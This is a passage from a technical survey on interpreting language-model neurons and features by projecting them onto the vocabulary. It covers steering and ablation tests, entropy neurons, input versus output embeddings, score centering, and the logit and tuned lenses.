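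*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that in real models, too, the effect of steering an autoencoder feature can vary across prompts or oppose the intended direction.

Ablation also succeeds more easily than steering. In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of 21 models to remove a factual concept, promote one, or replace one with another. At the best setting for each operation, removal succeeded in 61 of 66 cases, promotion in 28 and replacement in 23. One likely reason is that many changes, including general damage to the model, can remove a correct answer, but few can produce a particular new one. An ablation therefore needs a control, such as removing the same number of random neurons, before it counts as evidence for a specific function.

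### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares three sources of evidence about what a neuron or autoencoder feature does. The first is the usual set of texts that activate it most. The second is vocabulary projection, with 50 tokens from each end of the list. The third is an intervention that sets the feature to a high activation on 32 random text snippets and takes the tokens whose scores change most on average. In each case, a language model turns the evidence into a short description.

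They then tested the descriptions against the feature's inputs and outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For outputs, they steered the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", choosing strengths that changed the next-token distribution by a fixed amount. A judge model was given the resulting texts and two sets made by steering other random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

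| Descriptions that pass (%) | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output | Gemma residual features, input | Gemma residual features, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6 | 36.9 | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| Measured output changes | 74.0 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| One description from all three | 86.2 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Three descriptions joined | 84.9 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 66.9 |

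The neurons come from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, and the features come from autoencoders on Gemma-2 2B's residual stream. For neurons, projection gives the best output score, but it is only about 12 points above chance, and descriptions from activating texts score barely above chance. The input scores for neurons look much better, but a random description of a neuron should pass the input test about half the time. Autoencoder features are often at exactly zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure, so input scores for neurons and features are not comparable.

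The measured output changes surprisingly do no better than the projection, even though they come from an actual intervention and include the effects of later layers. For neurons, the difference is within the margin of error. The combined evidence helped a great deal for the Gemma features but did not improve the neurons' output score. Activating texts can also beat projection on the output side. For residual-stream features in Llama-3.1 8B, activating texts scored 71.8% and projection scored 64.2%.

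The output test also does not check sign. Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered each feature in both directions and did not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones, so a description can pass even if it mistakes one for the other.

The texts that activate a feature and its effect on the output need separate tests because they can involve different concepts. In one example, a feature is active mainly in texts about business competition, but it promotes the concept of war in the output, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who saw only the token list would label the feature "war" and expect it to be active in texts about military history. Among 100 autoencoder features whose descriptions passed both tests, the projection and the activating texts gave similar descriptions for 41. For 23, the descriptions covered different but compatible aspects. For another 23, the projection gave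 a more abstract description, and for the remaining 13 there was no clear relation.

A token list can still suggest what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied Gemma features that had never been active on the available data. They built prompts from the features' projections and from measured changes in the model's output. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features at least once, but only 9% of those in MLP layers.

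### Neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

Some neurons have a large effect on the output but no meaningful token list. Suppose the toy residual stream has a third dimension and every unembedding row is zero there. A neuron that adds (0, 0, 3) has a static score of zero for every token. But if the stream is (4, 0, 0) and normalization divides by length, the neuron changes the normalized vector from (1, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.6). The score of "dog" falls from 1 to 0.8 and that of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.72. All scores shrink by a fifth, so their order stays the same and the probabilities move closer together.

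Some GPT-2 neurons flatten or sharpen the whole next-token distribution. They are called entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and they have large weights but a small direct effect on the logits. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues decomposed the unembedding of GPT-2 Small into 768 perpendicular directions and measured how strongly it amplifies each. The amplification is close to zero for roughly the last dozen directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these.

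The test compared two versions of mean ablation on 25,600 tokens of web text, one that let the final normalization's divisor change and one that held it fixed. Because these neurons are in the last layer, holding the divisor fixed leaves only their direct effect. For 100 random neurons from that layer, the two versions did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons the difference was substantial, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

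Sorting such a neuron's scores still produces a list of top tokens, but those tokens' scores differ very little. Readers can't see this if the list is printed without the scores.

The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They shift the prediction toward or away from the overall token frequencies in text, which are a sensible default when the model is uncertain. Projection captures part of this effect, but the resulting list would probably contain very common or very rare tokens with no shared topic, and a reader might discard it as noise.

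Later work has mostly confirmed the role of entropy neurons and narrowed what they explain. Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium, and entropy fell by more than 3% while the model's loss changed by only 0.1%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, so these neurons do not seem to explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues had found that attention heads involved in copying influence entropy neurons, and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether the neurons also help regulate copying from the prompt.

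### Adding the later layers back

If direct projection fails because it skips the later layers, including those layers should improve the token list. Query Lens does this by multiplying a feature's value vector by the full product of Jacobians before the unembedding. To evaluate it, Lee and colleagues steered autoencoder features on 100 neutral prompts, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. A method's output score is the share of these tokens that appear in its own list of the top 25.

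| Output score (%) | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct projection | 12.6 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Setting the activation to zero | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Setting the activation to 10 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Query Lens | 15.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

Query Lens beat direct projection in these four settings and in five others with different autoencoders or a larger model. The confidence intervals overlap in five of the nine settings. The scores are averages, so they do not show how many individual features the new list is better for.

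The improvement is also small in absolute terms. In GPT-2 Small, direct projection finds about three of the 25 tokens and Query Lens about four. Both do worse on features from early layers, where more blocks follow, though the relative advantage of Query Lens is larger there. Zeroing the activation scores lowest in every column, even though it intervenes on the actual model. It measures the effect of moving from zero to the feature's natural activation, while steering pushes the activation well beyond that. Many features are also inactive on most text, where zeroing them changes nothing.

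A language model also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each list fitted a single theme. The average rose from 4.9 with direct projection to 6.0 with Query Lens in GPT-2 Small, and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen. Some features whose token lists are incoherent under direct projection therefore have a coherent effect that appears only after later layers have processed their output.

DV-Lens applies a similar correction to the model's own weights, including the value vectors of neurons, using Jacobians averaged over a set of prompts. Cui and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured response to small changes in activation. For MLP weights, the predicted direction was correct for 99.7% of tokens. The ranking was less accurate. Of the 64 tokens with the most extreme predicted changes, 32 at each end, 56.5% were also among those with the most extreme measured changes. Across MLP and attention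 weights, this overlap rose from 21% in the earliest layers tested to 67% in the latest. The comparison does not include direct projection, so it does not show how much the correction improved the predictions.

### From a coherent list to a function

Inferring a neuron's function from a coherent token list relies on several assumptions, and no single test checks all of them.

| Premise | Test |
|---|---|
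| The tokens share a theme that a random vector's list would lack | Have readers label real and random lists without knowing which is which |
| The neuron is active, with the expected sign, in the relevant contexts | Record its activations on ordinary text |
| The final normalization does not change the result much | Ablate the neuron with the divisor frozen and again with it free |
| Later layers pass the push on | Compare direct and total effects at natural activations |
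| The effect covers the theme, including words that are not on the list | Steer the neuron and judge the generated text, in varied contexts |
| The model relies on the neuron for this | Ablate it on a task that needs the theme, or patch its activation between prompts that differ in the theme |

Evidence for one premise often does not support the next. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that descriptions of what activates an autoencoder feature were most reliable at layer 0, the earliest layer tested, but the score for output effects there was 0.230 before refinement, about half the 0.468 at layer 24. Hoang and colleagues found few features with a consistent effect in a single direction. Features tied to static information, such as factual attributes, had structured effects more often than features tied to context-dependent operations. The premise that an effect covers a whole theme is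 therefore safer for a neuron that seems to promote country names than for one that seems to track which person a pronoun refers to.

Steering doesn't test whether the neuron normally reaches the chosen activation. ROTATE's ablations of value vectors have the same limitation. Successfully reading a concept from an intermediate state also doesn't show that the model uses it in later computation, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) notes.

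The premise that the model relies on the neuron is also hard to refute. If two neurons promote the same tokens and a later layer limits their combined effect, ablating either one may change almost nothing, because the other produces nearly the same effect alone. Ablating both would reveal the shared function, but not how much each neuron contributes when both are active.

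## Input embeddings, output embeddings and the geometry of the readout

Most of the token lists so far came from multiplying a vector by the unembedding. For some vectors, the model's other token matrix, the input embedding, is the better choice. The scores also depend on properties of the unembedding that are unrelated to the neuron, such as the length of its rows.

### Two matrices for one vocabulary

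The input embedding and the unembedding have the same shape, so a model can use one matrix for both, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 and Gemma tie their weights, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Qwen3 ties them only in versions with up to 4 billion parameters. Developers tie weights mainly to reduce the number of parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two separate matrices make up 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9% in Pythia-2.8B.

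Input and output embeddings serve quite different purposes. The input row for "New" has to give later layers information they can use, for example to predict "York", while the output row has to match final vectors in contexts where "New" comes next.

### Weights that read and weights that write

A neuron's input weights read from the residual stream, and its value vector writes to it. The stream starts as a row of the input embedding matrix, so multiplying a first-layer neuron's input weights by that matrix shows roughly how strongly the neuron responds to each token, ignoring normalization and anything attention has added. The unembedding is the right matrix for measuring the value vector's direct effect.

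Projecting a neuron's weights through the wrong matrix can give a clear but false answer. Suppose the toy model is untied, with input rows (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "the". A first-layer neuron with input weights (0, 1) responds to "dog" and not to "the". But in the unembedding, (0, 1) is the row for "the", so projecting the weights through that matrix ranks "the" first and gives "dog" a score of zero.

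In late layers, the residual stream contains more information about the model's upcoming prediction, so the unembedding is a reasonable choice for projecting input weights too. Davies's "California" neuron, for example, was in the last layer.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended projection from value vectors to all the main weights of a transformer, including attention. For a hidden state h, a neuron's input weights k and a token matrix W, their argument rests on an identity:

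```
h · k = (W h) · (W⁺ᵀ k),   where W⁺ W = I
```

The dot product of a hidden state and a neuron's input weights can be rewritten as the dot product of two lists with one entry per token. The first list is the hidden state's token scores. If those scores are meaningful, the second list, which they multiply entry by entry, should be too. Strictly, this means projecting input weights with the transposed pseudoinverse of the output embedding matrix (W⁺ᵀ) instead of the matrix itself.

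In practice, Dar and colleagues use the plain matrix, because people read only the largest entries of a projection. They tested how well projections preserve inner products when they kept only the 1,000 largest entries. On random vectors, the plain matrix scored 0.83 and the standard pseudo-inverse 0.10, though the pseudo-inverse did better when they kept many more entries.

Dar and colleagues also give a more intuitive argument. Input weights act as a detector, so a researcher can find what they detect by taking their inner product with each token's input embedding. This argument requires the input embedding matrix, whereas the first starts from output scores. They worked mainly with GPT-2, where the input and output embedding matrices are the same, so they did not have to choose between them. In an untied model, the two arguments produce different lists of tokens.

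The framework also ignores biases and LayerNorm, on the grounds that normalization changes only a vector's length. That is true only of the division step. The framework assumes that the model computes its scores with a single matrix, which is true of GPT-2 but not of BERT.

Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 on movie reviews and projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. For neurons' input weights and the attention weights that read from the residual stream, the resulting lists often contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The lists for value vectors and attention output weights did not. This is puzzling because projection has a firmer justification for weights that write to the stream.

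### How different the two matrices are

Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B. Separate training runs end up with different coordinates, so the researchers first fitted a map from one matrix to the other, either a rotation or an unrestricted linear map. They then averaged the cosine similarity between each token's two rows.

| Matrices compared | No alignment | Rotation | Linear map |
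|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |

The tied matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. The flexibility of the linear map inflates these numbers somewhat, since a map fitted to two random matrices of this size would reach a cosine of about 0.2.

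For reading neurons, the most important number is the 0.012 in the first row. These two matrices belong to the same model and share one residual stream, so they need no alignment. On average, a token's input row and output row are almost perpendicular. Reading a first-layer neuron's input weights through this model's unembedding is therefore not even an approximation of reading them through the input embedding. (The other two values without alignment are uninformative, because they compare separate training runs.)

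Lopardo and colleagues also counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbors two matrices share, and the tied matrix was again closer to the output matrix. For Qwen3, the tied 4B model shared 71% of neighbors with the untied 8B model's output matrix and 37% with its input matrix. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, the gap was small, at 41% against 37%. None of these comparisons perfectly isolates the effect of tying. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data, and the Qwen models differ in size.

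The likely cause is a gradient imbalance during training. In a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient to the shared matrix during the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input side's gradients by five, the shared matrix's similarity after 10,000 steps rose from 0.216 to 0.222 with an untied input matrix and fell from 0.384 to 0.369 with an untied output matrix. These changes are in the predicted direction but very small, and they come from one run per setting.

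In a tied model, the stream starts out as a row of the unembedding, which could make early layers easier to read. Lopardo and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, which fits a correction for each layer before the readout. At the input layer, the corrected readout differed from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 in the untied one. The gap was larger in the other two model pairs. These results do not support the idea that tying makes early token lists more trustworthy, though the measure concerns whole hidden states, and later layers may make up for the difference.

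Tying the input and output embeddings adds an ambiguity. If an early neuron in a tied model writes a vector close to the row for "dog", it may be making "dog" more likely as the next word, or it may be reinforcing the information that the current word is "dog" for later layers to use. The token list looks the same in both cases, so a researcher needs an intervention to tell them apart. In an untied model, a researcher can print one list from each embedding matrix and compare them.

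### Scores need a common zero

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding does not change its output. In the toy vocabulary, adding (0, 3) to every row lowers every score for the vector (2, −1) by 3.

| Token | Original score | After adding (0, 3) to every row | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | −1 | 0.925 |
| cat | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.625 |
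| 犬 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 0.525 |
| the | −1 | −4 | −2.075 |

The tokens have the same order from highest to lowest in each column. But a researcher who ranks them by absolute value, to catch both promotion and suppression, gets "dog" first from the original scores and "the" first from the shifted ones, although the two models behave identically.

Centering (subtracting the average score over the vocabulary) removes the ambiguity, and both versions then give the numbers in the last column. "The" still has the largest absolute value, which now means that the vector pushes "the" further below the average token than it pushes "dog" above it. Vocabulary kurtosis and skewness do not need centering because their formulas already subtract the mean.

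If we rank the uncentered scores in layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by absolute size, one neuron's top five tokens are versions of "coming" and "Up", with values from 0.312 down to 0.22. Their lead is probably large enough to keep them there after centering. Another neuron's top five are "hazi", "unders", "Lak", "OK" and "igrants", with values between 0.080 and 0.068, so a common shift of 0.02 could easily change which tokens make the list.

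Absolute values also hide the sign. A third neuron in the same layer has "disconnected", "connection", "connect" and "disconnect" among its top five tokens. It might promote all four, or promote "connection" and "connect" while suppressing "disconnected" and "disconnect".

TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, centers the unembedding by default, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) explains. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) centers the scores before measuring each layer's direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which studies how later layers compensate for ablations, also centers the scores, because a change that shifts them all equally would otherwise look specific to the correct token.

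*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) subtracts the average row of the output embedding matrix after every training step to keep the scores from growing too large, and proves that this leaves the output probabilities and the loss unchanged. In a tied model, the subtraction would also change the input embeddings. Centering a copy of the matrix avoids this when only a readout is needed.

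A small push changes a token's log probability in proportion to the token's score minus the average score weighted by the model's current probabilities. A centered score subtracts the unweighted average instead, so it doesn't measure this change. If the toy model already gives "the" almost all the probability, the weighted average is close to −1. A small push along (2, −1) then barely changes the log probability of "the", while that of "dog" rises in proportion to 2 − (−1) = 3.

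### The gain and bias of the final normalization

After dividing by the standard deviation or a similar measure of size, the final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. With s for the divisor, and leaving out LayerNorm's mean subtraction, the direct effect of a value vector v on token t per unit of activation is:

```
score(t) = sum over coordinates j of  W_U[t, j] × gain[j] × v[j] / s
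```

Unlike the divisor, the gain can change the order of the list. With a gain of (1, 3), the toy vector (2, −1) gives "dog" 2, 犬 1.6, "cat" 1.5 and "the" −3, which puts 犬 ahead of "cat". The gain is fixed, so we can multiply it into the columns of the unembedding once and reuse the result for every vector. The Llama scores above do not include the gain.

LayerNorm also adds a learned bias, which raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount whatever the input. This term is part of the readout in the logit lens, but it does not belong in a value vector's token list, because the model adds it once rather than once per neuron. In GPT-2, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found a correlation of 0.656 between this fixed term and the logarithm of token frequency. Removing the term moved the correct answer in the logit lens at layer 0 from rank 43 to rank 910. Some of the apparent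 success of an early readout may therefore come from a general preference for common tokens.

### Row length and token frequency

A score is the product of the vector's length, the length of the token's row and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the row. Cosine similarity drops both lengths, so it can rank the tokens differently. For the toy vector (2, −1), "dog" and 犬 tie at a cosine of 0.89, ahead of "cat" at 0.84, although "cat" has a higher score than 犬.

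The score is the better measure of a neuron's effect on the output because the model uses row lengths. Cosine similarity can help show which tokens a vector resembles, but it depends on where the rows are centered. Subtracting the average row changes the cosines to 0.98 for "cat", 0.97 for "dog" and 0.78 for 犬, which moves 犬 from a tie for first place to a clear third without changing the model's behavior.

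Tokens with long rows also appear more often in lists produced by random vectors. For a vector with a random direction, the standard deviation of a token's score is proportional to the length of its row. If most rows have length 1, a token whose row has length 2 will score above three standard deviations of the ordinary scores about 50 times as often as an ordinary token. This is another reason to compare a neuron's list with lists from random vectors. If the tokens of one script have shorter rows on average, that script will be underrepresented even when the neuron has no preference between scripts.

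Row length depends partly on token frequency. In the untied OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that output rows were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, and shorter again for the most common tokens. The input rows had hardly changed from their initial lengths.

### Under-trained tokens

Some tokens hardly occur in the training data because developers build the tokenizer first, often from different text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find such tokens from the input and output embedding matrices. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that is under-trained in two later models, GPT-J and Phi-2.

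In an untied model, the input row of a token that never occurs in training receives no learning signal, so it stays near its starting value, or shrinks toward zero if training includes weight decay. The output row does change, because every training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer. Tokens that never occur all receive similar updates, so their output rows end up pointing in a similar direction, which lets the model give them all very low scores at once.

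For untied models, Land and Bartolo therefore looked for short input rows. For tied models, they looked for rows close in angle to the average row of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%. They confirmed 67 of 999 candidates in GPT-2 XL, 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 of 5,117 in Gemma 2B.

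If a value vector points partly along these tokens' common direction, all their scores rise together, and they may appear side by side near the top of the neuron's token list. They can come from several scripts. Land and Bartolo's examples include a Hindi string meaning "Hindi shopping" in Gemma, the Japanese word ending ーション in Llama 3 70B, and many fragments of code and usernames. A reader could mistake such a mixture for a multilingual neuron, when the tokens share only their absence from the training data. ROTATE masks some of these tokens from the start for a related reason, and they could be masked in an ordinary list too.

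### What the model's behavior says about angles

The problem with cosine similarity goes further than centering. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the following change leaves every output probability the same, for any invertible matrix A and any vector b:

```
each unembedding row u    becomes   A u + b
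each final vector x       becomes   (Aᵀ)⁻¹ x
```

The vector b is the common shift from before. The matrix A can stretch the space and so change the angles between rows. For example, we can multiply the second coordinate of every toy row by 10 and divide the second coordinate of the final vector by 10. The final vector changes from (2, −1) to (2, −0.1), and all four scores stay the same. But the cosine between the rows for "dog" and "cat" falls from 0.99 to 0.67.

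In a real model, multiplying a column of the unembedding by 10 and dividing the matching gain by 10 leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Since training depends on the final vectors and the unembedding only through these probabilities, Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why ordinary angles should reflect meaning.

This change preserves the inner product of a row and a final vector, apart from a constant shift that centering removes, but it does not preserve the angle between two rows. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point more generally. A vector that reads from a state and one that is added to a state are different mathematical objects, even if a computer stores both as lists of the same length. When the coordinates stretch, one grows and the other shrinks. Taking the cosine between a neuron's input weights and its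 value vector therefore requires a choice of geometry, while projecting the value vector onto the unembedding does not.

Actual transformers allow fewer changes of coordinates than the softmax alone would. Stretching one coordinate of the residual stream would change the divisor in every normalization step and so change the model's behavior. Once we multiply the normalization gains into the neighboring matrices, the remaining possible changes are mostly rotations and uniform rescaling, which preserve angles. Park and colleagues' argument is therefore most serious for cosines computed on the raw unembedding.

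They propose a different inner product, in which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. Language and gender, for example, can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the idea to language concepts, computes this inner product by first rescaling the space so that the unembedding rows vary equally in all directions. The result does not depend on the choice of A.

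Two papers raise objections. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* notes that ordinary angles sometimes reflect meaning reasonably well, and argues that gradient descent can favor such solutions even though the training objective does not require them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions Park and colleagues observed appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Near-perpendicular directions under the new inner product are therefore weak evidence that it captures the concepts' meaning.

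### Translations in the two matrices

Whether a vector that promotes "dog" also promotes 犬 depends on how the unembedding arranges translations. Translations in different scripts usually have separate rows. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) notes that different scripts share very few tokens.

The toy vocabulary is unrealistic because the model could never choose 犬 as the most likely token in a Japanese sentence. The rows for "dog" and 犬 are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0), so "dog" scores higher whenever the final vector's first coordinate is positive. Adding a third coordinate for language fixes this. With rows (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 1), the final vector (2, −1, 1) gives "dog" a score of 2 and 犬 a score of 2.6. An unembedding therefore has to separate translations in some direction, though they can share most of their other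 coordinates. Input embeddings don't need this separation, at least not for the model to produce the right output token.

In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) studied the input embeddings of two multilingual model families. They sorted tokens by Unicode category, using the script for letters and a class such as numbers or punctuation for everything else. The results differed greatly between the two models, each with about 3.5 billion parameters.

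| | XLM-R-XL | mT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier for the category | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Average number of categories among a token's 50 nearest neighbors | 1.64 | 7.61 |

In mT5's embedding space, the neighbors of "Nike" include its Japanese, Arabic and Korean spellings. In XLM-R, they are other Latin-script names such as "Adidas", "Sony" and "Toyota". Even in mT5, a linear classifier recovers a token's script from its embedding most of the time, so translations can have nearby embeddings that still encode their script.

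Wen-Yi and Mimno do not identify the cause. It may matter that XLM-R ties its input and output matrices and mT5 does not. If output gradients dominate a tied matrix, its rows would have to separate languages, which fits the result. But the models also differ in architecture and training, and two model families are too few to test the idea. Neither is a decoder-only model like GPT-2 or Llama. The layout also differs in the smallest BLOOM model that Wen-Yi and Mimno tested, which shared only 5 to 10 of a token's 100 nearest neighbors with XLM-R and mT5.

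The layout of a model's input embeddings cannot stand in for the layout of its output embeddings. In OLMo-1B, where the two matrices are untied, they shared fewer than half of a token's ten nearest neighbors. Kim and Lee (2025) examined the output side in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*. They trained classifiers to recognize a sentence's language from hidden states in six models, then assigned each unembedding row to the language whose classifier weights had the highest cosine similarity with it. In models trained on a substantial amount of Chinese, 16.4% of the tokens assigned to Chinese were in Chinese characters, compared with 3.9% in models trained mostly on English.

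Kim and Lee interpret the difference as an effect of the training data on the model's geometry, but they do not report what share of each vocabulary is Chinese. If that share is about 16% in the first group and 4% in the second, assigning tokens at random would give the same result. The figures for Spanish, French and German, all at or below 2%, are even harder to interpret, because the method recognized these languages by accented letters and most of their tokens have none.

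High cosines between translations can also be misleading. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs of hidden states in six representative models. For token rows too, a cosine of 0.9 between "dog" and 犬 means little until we know the value for unrelated pairs. Subtracting the average vector before computing cosines usually makes the comparison more informative.

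Developers can also deliberately place the embeddings of translations close together. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) adds tokens to decoder-only models and partially aligns their input and output embeddings with those of words that have similar meanings. In such a model, a token list with the same word in several languages may partly reflect how the developers built the new embeddings.

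## Lenses fitted to text

Most of the readings so far used only matrices that come with the model. A fitted lens adds a map, estimated from a body of text, between the vector and the unembedding. The map can correct for differences between layers, but it also makes the token list depend on the fitting text. This matters most for a neuron that is active mainly in one language when the fitting text is in another.

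### Drift between layers

The logit lens fails when a model represents the same information along different directions at different layers, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They measured it in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of its hidden states, which record how much each coordinate varies over a sample of text and which coordinates vary together. Layers that were further apart had less similar matrices. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 initially hid this pattern because they vary far more than the others. The matrix often changed sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses to interpret every other layer.

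A second problem is that the later layers may add a nonzero vector on average. In the toy vocabulary, suppose they add (0, 4) on average, whatever the input. For the hidden state (2, −1), the logit lens ranks "dog" first and "the" last. Adding the average gives (2, 3), with scores of 3 for "the", 2.1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1.6 for 犬. The logit lens would underrate "the" on almost every input.

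Belrose and colleagues found a large bias of this kind in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They averaged each token's probability over a sample of text, once for the logit lens and once for the model's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which is zero for identical distributions, was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. A token drawn from the model's average output is therefore typically 16 to 32 times less probable under the lens's average. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes.

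In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers. If the lens ranks "dog" first at the word "dog", the ranking may only identify the current word, not what the model is about to predict.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses both problems with a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

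```
logit lens:  z = W_U · Norm(x_l)
tuned lens:  z = W_U · Norm(A_l x_l + b_l)
```

The matrix handles the change of coordinates, and the constant, or bias, stands in for the average of what later layers add. Together they form an affine map, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator. The model's own weights stay fixed. With p for the model's final next-token distribution and q for the lens's distribution, training adjusts A and b to minimize the average divergence:

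```
KL(p, q) = p_1 log(p_1 / q_1) + p_2 log(p_2 / q_2) + ...
```

The training target is the model's own prediction, not the word that came next in the text. If the model wrongly predicts "Lyon", training pushes the lens toward "Lyon" too. Training therefore does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

Each translator starts as the identity with no bias, which is equivalent to the logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Belrose and colleagues used held-out text from the model's own training distribution where possible. No such text was public for GPT-2 or BLOOM, so they used the Pile. The translators for BLOOM, a multilingual model, were therefore trained on mainly English text.

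The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. A translator trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger where the layers' covariance matrices differed more (a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity), which supports drift as the explanation for the logit lens's failures.

### Causal basis extraction

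A lens can predict the model's output well by relying on directions that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction. Let f be the tuned lens at some layer. The influence of a direction v on the lens is the average change in the lens's output when they erase v:

```
influence(v) = average of KL( f(x), f(x with its component along v set to the mean) )
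```

An optimizer searches for the most influential direction, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The researchers then erase each direction from the model's hidden states, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, as erasing even the least influential directions changed its output slightly.

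A direction can matter to both the lens and the model but affect their outputs differently. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of a hidden state along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's outputs. These changes were more similar in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

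### Information that was not there yet

These tests do not rule out a standing objection to the tuned lens, which is that its translator can predict an output the model has not yet computed. Suppose a hidden state encodes "France" and "capital", and a later layer uses both to retrieve "Paris". In the training text, states with these two components tend to come before the output "Paris", so the translator can learn this association and rank "Paris" first several layers before the model has retrieved it. Causal basis extraction would not reveal the problem, because the model also relies on the "France" and "capital" directions.

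*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, includes an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the answer to a prompt is "red" and the unstated intermediate step is "Mars". The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both show "Mars" before "red", but the tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward.

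In roughly the first third of the same model's layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the bias. When the researchers removed it, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. The tokens that the tuned lens lists for these early layers therefore depend little on the input.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens's early predictions are mostly very common tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They interpret this as the model making statistical guesses before it has gathered much context, and they checked whether the lens itself could be producing the pattern.

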